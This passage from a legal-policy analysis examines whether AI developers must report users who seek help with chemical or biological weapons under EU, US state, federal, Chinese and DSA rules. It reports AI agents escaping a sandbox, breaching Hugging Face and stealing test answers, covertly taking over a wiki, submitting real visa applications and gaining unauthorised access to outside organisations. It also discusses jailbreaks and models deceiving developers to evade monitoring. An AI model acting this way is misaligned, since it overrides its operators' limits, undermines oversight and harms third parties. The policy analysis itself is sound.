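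The first report covers when the incident began and ended, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the material that shows the model's involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. If the company lacks some of this information, it records the gap and reports anyway. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report follows within 60 days of the incident's resolution, which under the Code means that the company has taken corrective measures. This report adds an analysis of the root cause, including what the user typed, what the model answered, and which safeguards failed or were no obstacle. It also describes any patterns in the company's monitoring that are plausibly connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The company keeps the documentation for at least five years.

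Suppose a model helps with a poisoning that kills two people on 1 March, and its developer learns of the model's role from the police on 20 March. The first report is due by 30 March and an update by 27 April. If the developer finishes its corrective measures on 15 May, the final report is due by 14 July.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the Commission's template for these reports to 4 November 2025. The template's fields follow the Code's list. Oddly, as Act legal noticed, it has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

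For weapons attempts, a more important omission from the list itself is the user's identity. A company might name the user when describing the chain of events, but most of the items are about how the model behaved. That makes sense for a report to a regulator, which must keep what it receives confidential under Article 78 of the Act (section 8). A company that has reported to the AI Office may therefore still need to make a separate referral to the police.

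### What a signature commits a company to

Twenty-nine organisations had signed the Code by February 2026, and OpenAI is a full signatory. The duty to report comes from Article 55, which binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed. Companies that have not signed can comply by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

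Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable for companies. According to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. But under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Act legal describes Commitment 9 as "a set of binding obligations", while also calling the Code voluntary. The first description is slightly too strong. A signatory that reports a death on the twelfth day instead of the tenth breaks its commitment, but it breaks the law only if twelve days was an undue delay. The missed deadline would be evidence against it. The ten-day limit would not apply to a company that never signed, though the AI Office could still treat ten days as a fair measure of "undue".

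Companies may also worry that a report will be used against them. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission takes the same view. Act legal compares these reports to data-breach notices under EU privacy law, which do not automatically lead to penalties, but cautions that the principle may not hold in practice.

### The test cases under Article 55

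In case A, where the model refuses to help with a toxin, Article 55 does not require a report because none of the four harms has resulted. The request might count as one of many entries in the company's monitoring of how people misuse its model.

Case A is probably not a near miss under the Code either. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Unlike Wei and Heim's account, its definition doesn't require that luck or an outsider prevented the harm, so a very literal reader could include every refusal because the safeguard might have failed. But the term would then cover so many harmless conversations that it would be of little use.

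The duty best fits Case C, in which a model helped to prepare an attack that injures people. Serious injuries come under limb (a), and a signatory has 15 days to report them, or 10 if somebody dies. Article 55(1)(c) does not specify where the harm must take place, so an attack outside the EU might also count if the model is on sale inside it.

Even in case C, the duty applies only if the company concludes that its model probably contributed. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge shows how this condition could exclude a serious attack. The attacker's messages to ChatGPT were evidence of what the attacker might do. But unless ChatGPT's replies helped or encouraged the attack, it would be hard to argue that the model led to the deaths, even indirectly. If the shooting had happened in Europe under the current rules, OpenAI might have had no duty under Article 55 to report the case, before or after the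 attack.

### Does any wording bring case B in?

In case B, the model gives useful help and the user seems to be buying materials. The argument that developers must report this case relies more on the Code's rules about systemic risk than on Commitment 9.

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a "Model Report", which explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Every signatory must assess certain risks, including CBRN weapons. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The listed examples include near misses involving the model or a similar one. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. Similarly, Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its general safety framework if near misses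 suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

Suppose the developer in case B had justified releasing its model by arguing that the safeguards reliably stop people from getting help with toxins. A user getting such help and then shopping for materials is evidence that the argument was wrong. On this view, the developer should update its Model Report, and the AI Office would learn of the safeguard's failure before anybody was poisoned. The Code's recitals support a broad reading. Under them, signatories should interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and precaution is appropriate where the science is incomplete.

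The argument against such a duty starts from the Code's definition of a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident did not materialise, which means a near miss cannot also be a serious incident. Commitment 9 treats near misses as background data for the report on a serious incident. A company could therefore send the AI Office its records of case B in the final report on case C, after the attack. The Code also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so even a very purposive reading of the Code could not make an unfinished plot a serious incident.

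The drafters set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even though these need not injure anybody and the Act's definition does not mention them by name. They could have added a similar provision for serious help with a CBRN weapon but did not.

The wording also creates a timing problem, because "ultimately did not materialise" describes a plan that is over, and the user in case B is still buying materials. When a report could do the most good, case B is therefore neither a serious incident nor, strictly, a near miss. This matters less under Measure 7.6, where near misses are only an example and the general test is whether the company's justification still stands. But that measure allows a "reasonable amount of time" for an update, which might be weeks, and the update would describe a weakness in the model without necessarily mentioning the buyer.

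The stronger reading is that a signatory does not have to file a serious-incident report about case B, but may have to update its Model Report. A single success by a very persistent user might not "materially" undermine the justification, though repeated successes would be harder to dismiss. A signatory that today received requests similar to the poison requests put to ChatGPT in 2025 could hardly leave its Model Report unchanged.

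The AI Office can also request information from developers, such as how often users got past a model's biological safeguards. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, it presented ways that data on how people use a released model can inform the assessment of systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A duty to report a suspected attempt is more likely to come from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, whose Article 18 covers suspected threats to life (section 5).

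### Enforcement since August 2026

Nobody could enforce Article 55 in its first year. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

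The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission can also impose fines for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures. Member states decide the penalties for failing to report under Article 73.

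The known cases so far involve AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, rather than users who wanted weapons. They are still the best evidence of how companies and the Commission treat events that did little or no harm.

In spring 2026, agents run by OpenAI took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts over about two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI confirmed the events on 5 September, and two days later The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission had received an incident report. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was undue.

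Nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the Code's deadlines do not cover this kind of event. OpenAI filed a report anyway, perhaps because it considered the website takeover a cybersecurity breach, or perhaps just because it wanted a good relationship with a regulator that had recently gained the power to fine it.

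OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems", within a few months of the first. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report. The headline of Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but the article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. Neither journalists nor lawyers can state the threshold precisely. A developer with a case like B would have at least as much room to decide that it did not have to report to the AI Office.

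Another dispute is about models that are not yet on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had never released the model mainly responsible. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before release and that Article 55(1)(c) relates to market access. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. This matters less for weapons attempts, because members of the public nearly always use released models. The exception would be if a company gave an unreleased model to a small group of outside testers and one of them turned out to be dangerous.

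OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Anthropic's case involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the requests addressed security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Such monitoring is how a developer would find a weapons request.

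On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

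## Do US state or federal rules require it?

No American law in force requires a developer to report a weapons attempt that has hurt nobody. California has had a reporting law since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three partly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they require developers to report help with such a weapon only after harm has occurred. Since October 2026 the White House has also told AI companies that they must disclose incidents, but it has not explained what happens to a company that doesn't. The proposal that would cover the most attempts is a bill that Congress has not passed.

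### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers. The law's text, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), defines these as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so SB 53 doesn't cover some models that are subject to Article 55 of the EU AI Act. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

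Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but the law penalises only large ones for failing to. California's Attorney General can sue them for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and had little revenue would have the same duty but would face no fine. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million while narrowing the bill to answer its opponents (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A million dollars is not much to a company that spends billions on computing, so the prospect of a public lawsuit probably matters more than the fine.

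Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that much of it would change to match California's wording. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and can make rules. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) listed penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance trade, the state's Attorney General enforces the Act and private individuals cannot sue under it.

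Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and large developers' duty to have a safety framework start a year later.

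| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because the companies they cover will operate in all three states. If so, anything the three laws leave out is, in practice, missing nationwide.

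All three define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
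- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Only deception is reportable before any harm occurs. A user who wants a weapon comes in, if at all, under catastrophic risk.

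### Weapons in the definition, harm in the trigger

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

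Help with weapons is therefore one of the main risks the law covers. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce this risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. But the reporting duty applies to harm that results from the risk, so a developer does not have to tell the state when a user appears to be using its model to make a nerve agent, even if the developer has publicly warned that the model might help somebody do so.

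The amount of harm that makes an incident reportable is open to interpretation. On the natural reading, a catastrophic risk has materialised only once more than 50 people are dead or seriously hurt, or damage exceeds $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena read the clause this way and consider the threshold exceptionally high for such a basic report. On a looser reading, harm of any size counts once a risk of that kind has started to come true, so a nerve-agent attack on a crowded station would be reportable even if it killed only three people. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, which slightly supports the looser reading, but a company's lawyers would still probably advise that three deaths are not enough.

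The law also makes an exception for information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a chatbot repeated a published method for making a poison, its developer could argue that, regardless of the number of deaths, the risk was not catastrophic as the law defines it.

California's legislators chose this emphasis on harm. One of the amendments made in response to the bill's opponents limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the committee analysis.

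### Deadlines and the contents of a report

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul wanted the same limit in New York, but legislators got a shorter one. The text published by the New York State Senate gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has.

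"Reasonable belief" here must be about something that has already happened, so the duty is narrower than the phrase suggests. A developer must report if it reasonably believes its model contributed to a catastrophic attack last week, even without proof, but it need not report a reasonable belief that a user will carry out an attack next week.

The clause on urgent cases is also easy to misread. In California, a developer that finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. For weapons, there is no critical safety incident until somebody has been harmed, so the clause does not create a duty to warn of planned attacks. It could apply to an attack that is still going on, such as one with a pathogen that keeps spreading after the first victims fall ill, but not to a user who means to release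 the pathogen tomorrow. Illinois also has a 24-hour limit, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, and New York's Act has its own clause on imminent risk.

The report can be very short. California and New York both require the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state requires the user's identity, what the user asked for, or which safeguard failed, although a developer could put any of these in the description. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, eventually requires an analysis of the root cause. In California, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

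California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports developers send. It may pass them on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the office must also write an anonymized annual summary. Because a model's help with a weapon is clearly reportable only after a very large disaster, the first summary could easily contain no weapons cases.

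### The test cases under state law

In case A, the model refuses to help with a toxin. None of the three states requires a report, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer.

In case B, the model gives useful help and the user seems to be buying materials. This is close to the danger described in the definition of catastrophic risk, but without harm there is nothing to report. A lawyer might argue instead that the developer has "lost control" of a model once a user has persuaded it to bypass its safeguards, which is possible because SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". But that category also requires death or injury, and a model that does what its user wants is still under the user's control.

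In Case C, an attack injures people, and the duty to report depends mainly on the number of victims. If a chemical weapon seriously injures 60 people and a model's expert-level help contributed materially, the developer must report to California within 15 days of discovering this. If the attack instead kills two people, the developer probably has no duty in any of the three states, although it might have to report to the EU's AI Office within ten days. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people and injured 27, would not qualify, both because it had too few victims and because a shooting by a person is not on the law's list of catastrophic events.

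SB 53 might bring case B to light less directly. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, point out that this makes a company's commitments legally binding. If a company promised in its framework to tell the police about every user who obtained serious help with a nerve agent, California could fine it for failing to do so. But no company has to make that promise, and the possibility of a fine gives companies a reason not to make it.

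The law also protects employees who manage these risks when they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. This protection would have been little help to the OpenAI employees who wanted to alert the police before Tumbler Ridge. An employee would have a stronger claim to it if they saw a biological version of case B and their managers refused to act.

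### The Hugging Face breach

Events in July 2026 tested the shared definition. OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block risky cyber activity and relied instead on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access.

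The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the sandbox. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to the test they were taking. Apparently nobody had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were behind it.

Arnold and Llerena compared these facts with the four categories and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Nobody was injured and the damage was small, so the categories that depend on harm did not apply. The agents had escaped the limits OpenAI set for them, but the loss-of-control category also depends on harm.

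That left deception, which has several conditions that must all be met. The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Or they may simply have tried every available method. Public accounts don't reveal whether they hid their actions. The condition about tests was arguably met, because the researchers wanted to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the event show a material increase in catastrophic risk, since a break-in that cost little money is far less serious than 50 deaths.

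Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a developer work out whether its model was being deceptive, and whether the danger has grown, before it knows if it must report, even though a report is supposed to help answer those questions. Weapons attempts raise the same problem. The danger in case B depends largely on who the user is, which the police can find out more easily than the developer can.

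OpenAI voluntarily published a summary of the breach. If it had instead filed only what the law required, California would have received a date and a few sentences. The state would not have learned how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, or whether anything similar had happened before.

### The case for light state duties

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 put their recommendations into effect through what the committee analysis calls a "very light-touch approach". Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes. A duty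 to report suspicious users might have kept SB 53 from passing, which would have left New York and Illinois with no working law to copy.

There are also practical arguments for a light duty. Two companies can usually agree on how many people an attack has injured, but their reviewers might disagree about whether a user is dangerous. A rule based on harm also produces few reports, so a small state office can read all of them. A state emergency office may also be the wrong place to send suspicions about biological weapons. Even Arnold and Llerena, who want broader duties, think states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security.

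The main weakness of the light approach is that an attack with more than 50 victims will be in the news long before the 15 days are up. The police could still learn from a report that a model played a part, which they might otherwise miss. But the government would learn little else, and too late to stop the attack.

The work required of companies doesn't justify such a high threshold either, since four short items take about an hour to write. Arnold and Llerena argue that because the paperwork is so light, the law can cover a wider range of events and reserve the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. That seems right for cases like B, where the model has given real help. It is less convincing for refused requests, because there could be thousands of reports and somebody has to read them. Section 6 covers wording that might separate the two kinds of case.

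### What Congress has considered

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have described their training activities, the security of their models' weights and the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. The rule would not have required companies to report anything about their users. The proposal relied on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department never finalized the rule.

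A more relevant proposal is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the bill covers. A developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that "reportable activity" has occurred, even if nobody has been injured. The deadline would be shorter if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

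Under the bill, reportable activity includes a model's capabilities if they could give significant help with CBRN or explosive weapons to people who couldn't otherwise make them. The help must be serious enough to endanger national security or public safety. The bill also covers near misses, which it defines much as Wei and Heim do. In a near miss, serious harm was reasonably likely, and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as a third party's conduct or a user's lack of capability or intent.

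The mention of intent could make the duty broad. Suppose a chatbot gives a curious student accurate instructions for a mass poisoning, and no one is harmed only because the student doesn't want to hurt anyone. The developer would arguably have to report this, and some of the answers ChatGPT gave about poisons in 2025 might qualify too. The duty would depend on how dangerous the answer was, so the developer would not need to guess what the user meant to do with it. The wording is awkward, though, because it is hard to argue that harm was ever "reasonably likely" if the user never intended any.

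The bill would still not cover case A, because a refusal is a safeguard that worked. It would probably cover case B, even while the user was still buying materials, because the model's answers would be evidence of a dangerous capability and the risk would be ongoing. In case C, the developer would have to report if the danger was serious enough, but the bill sets no minimum number of victims.

The report's contents would also differ from the states' lists. A developer would have to include any known or suspected "threat actor", which in case B would presumably mean the user. Commerce could share this information with the police and intelligence agencies. The bill would largely prevent courts and governments from using a report against the developer that filed it, but they could still use it to prevent a danger or enforce the bill. It offers the user no similar protection. Developers that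 failed to comply could face penalties of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately.

The Secretary would in turn have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The deadline would be 48 hours for reports of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and 30 days for supplemental reports. The text seems to set no deadline for an ordinary first report, which may be a drafting error.

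A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, has support from both parties. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It aims to set national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows the states' definition of a critical safety incident, except that theft of weights and loss of control would count even without injury. This change would have made the Hugging Face breach much easier to classify. It would not affect case B, because weapons misuse would still be reportable only as harm from a catastrophic risk.

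Neither bill seems close to becoming law. In July, the Moran bill, H.R. 9477, had one sponsor and had been referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

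### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

The White House has acted faster than Congress, but its authority to act is less certain. At the end of September 2026, after a series of breaches by AI agents acting on their own, President Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

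Trump also signed an accord with the leaders of several companies, including Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord endorses outside auditors and precautions on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended actions by models. The accord is not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding".

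The demand for disclosure followed an incident in which a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Anthropic told the department about it on 8 October. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form and used that instead (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

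The Force responded the next day in a statement to Axios, saying that notifying the government of security incidents and fixing them was a national security obligation and not optional for AI companies. But the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The Force's leaders also warned that delayed notification by companies "will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

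The statement probably did not create a legal duty. A task force normally needs a statute, or a regulation made under one, to bind companies, and the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The government can put pressure on companies in other ways. Days after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission raised the threat of legal action over product safety. But it would be hard to make such a case against a company that failed to report a weapons request if its customers came to no harm.

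Even a duty to disclose immediately starts only when a company notices the problem. Another of Anthropic's test models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew. California's 15-day deadline has the same weakness because it also runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its users badly has less to report.

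Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is designing the system companies will use to report. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Of these, jailbreaks are the most likely to include weapons attempts. The developer in case B might have to report a jailbreak if the user had tricked the model into helping, but would have no jailbreak to report if the model had simply answered the user's request, even though the user would be just as dangerous. The Force has 120 days from its first meeting, or until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

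At a White House meeting on November 12, Force officials offered companies an incentive to share information by advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. They thought that existing standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be discouraging companies from sharing it. The worry is reasonable because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew could help prevent the next incident, but could also help someone sue or prosecute the company. Offering this incentive also suggests that officials did not expect companies to report simply because the Force had told them to.

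The advice would probably not reassure a developer whose model had given out a working recipe for a toxin. It concerns cyber liability, agencies can ignore it, and it does not stop state attorneys general or victims' families from suing. The Moran bill's protection would be firmer because, if passed, it would be law and apply in court.

### Why the control-incident guidance leaves out most misuse

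On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The guidance is mainly about "control incidents". Hoefer describes these as events in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures the operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit this description, and the Hugging Face breach would too, so the guidance covers the kind of event that the state laws handle badly. It also covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of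 a control incident, and sets up channels for reporting both to the three agencies.

Weapons requests are different because the model is following a user's instructions, even when its answer is harmful, such as an explanation of how to make a toxin. The guidance also excludes events caused mainly by an adversary's directions, such as a prompt injection, which is a command hidden in material that the model reads. Cases A, B and C all begin with a person's request, so none is a control incident. The focus on training and evaluation also excludes most weapons requests, because they go to released models.

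The distinction makes sense for the guidance's purpose, because records that mixed the two kinds of incident would be harder to learn from. If an agent escapes from a sandbox unprompted, engineers need to fix the sandbox or the model's training. If a person persuades a model to help with a poison, engineers need to fix the model's safeguards, and the police may need to look for that person.

Some events could still involve both misuse and a control incident. Suppose a company is testing an agent before release, and an outside tester with bad intentions asks it how to make a toxin. The agent answers and then, without being told to, gets round a spending limit and orders the ingredients. The guidance wouldn't cover the answer, but the order would probably be a control incident. The company could tell the three agencies about the order without mentioning the tester who asked for the recipe.

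## What happens when firms must report suspicion instead of harm?

In case B, a user has received useful help with a toxin and seems to be buying materials. No incident-reporting law in the EU or the US states requires the developer to report that user to the police, but a law triggered by suspicion could. China has such a law for generative AI, and the EU has one for online services, though it may not apply to chatbots. Canada's government resisted calls for such a duty after Tumbler Ridge and proposed that companies disclose how they make referrals. Outside AI, banks and internet companies have reported suspicions for decades, and their record gives some idea of how many reports such a duty produces and how many get used.

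### China's two duties

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop its model from producing or spreading it, remove it, correct the model (for example by further training), and report the matter to the relevant authorities. A provider that discovers a user using its service for illegal activities must act against the user, for instance with a warning or a suspension, and report that too.

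The article sets no deadline in days and does not define how sure the provider has to be, though "discovers" suggests more than a hunch. In practice, a company probably reports well before it is certain, because the authorities can punish it if they later decide it missed something.

In case A, the model refused, so it produced nothing illegal, and one question about a toxin is weak evidence of a crime. A Chinese developer probably wouldn't have to report it, though a nervous one might. Case B probably triggers both duties, because the answer would count as illegal content whoever asked for it, and the purchases suggest that the user is preparing a crime.

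Article 11 of the same measures requires providers to collect little personal information and not to share it illegally. These rules hardly limit the reports that Article 14 requires. The term "illegal activities" also covers political offences, so few democracies would want to copy the wording.

### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's nearest equivalent is *Article 18* of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), a general law on online services. It applies to hosting services, which are companies that store information for their users. If such a company becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of someone has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country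 is concerned, it must inform the police in the country where it is established or has its legal representative, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both.

Weapons attempts fit this wording well. The Act's recitals give terrorist offences as an example of what the article covers, and a 2017 EU directive requires member states to criminalise research into CBRN weapons when it has a terrorist aim. A plan to poison a relative has no terrorist aim, but it also fits the wording because it plainly threatens a life.

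Case A would probably not require a report, because a single refused question does not make a crime seem likely. Case B would, if Article 18 applies to the developer. The article does not require the threat to be imminent, so the user's slow progress through a shopping list would not justify waiting. If the Tumbler Ridge attacker had lived in Europe, OpenAI would have found its decision not to report in June 2025 harder to justify under this test than under its own. It would have had to decide whether the messages made an attack seem likely, but not whether the attack would come soon.

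The Act does not impose a general duty on companies to monitor their users, so a developer that doesn't monitor them may never become aware of anything it would have to report. Once it is aware, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to report.

Companies still have little guidance on what to report. The European Commission ran a consultation on Article 18 from 18 November 2025 to 9 January 2026, partly to collect examples of the crimes each country considers in scope. Its questionnaire, available as BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*, says the article is open to interpretation on those crimes and on which details the authorities must receive. The Commission published its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026) in March. Germany does have a central portal through which hosting services can send such reports to its federal police,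 described in Bundeskriminalamt's *Submission of notices to the BKA*.

### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest tier of rules as a search engine. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced this decision and two others, which put Reddit and Roblox in the equivalent class for platforms. Platforms are a kind of hosting service, so Article 18 certainly applies to Reddit and Roblox, but it may not apply to ChatGPT because search engines are not necessarily hosts.

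The Commission's description leaves room for ChatGPT to be both a search engine and another kind of service. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' queries, including by searching the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect that many questions raised by the designation will be answered only as the Commission supervises OpenAI.

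The argument that ChatGPT is a host starts from the fact that it seems to store information at users' request. It keeps the text they type and the files they upload, which they come back to later, as well as the customised versions of the chatbot that they build and share.

On the other side, people use a chatbot to get answers, and the model writes them. Storage could be a side effect, as it is when a search engine keeps a history of queries. This argument has some force for the chatbot's replies but much less for weapons requests, because the evidence of an attempt is mostly in the user's own messages, which are information the user has provided.

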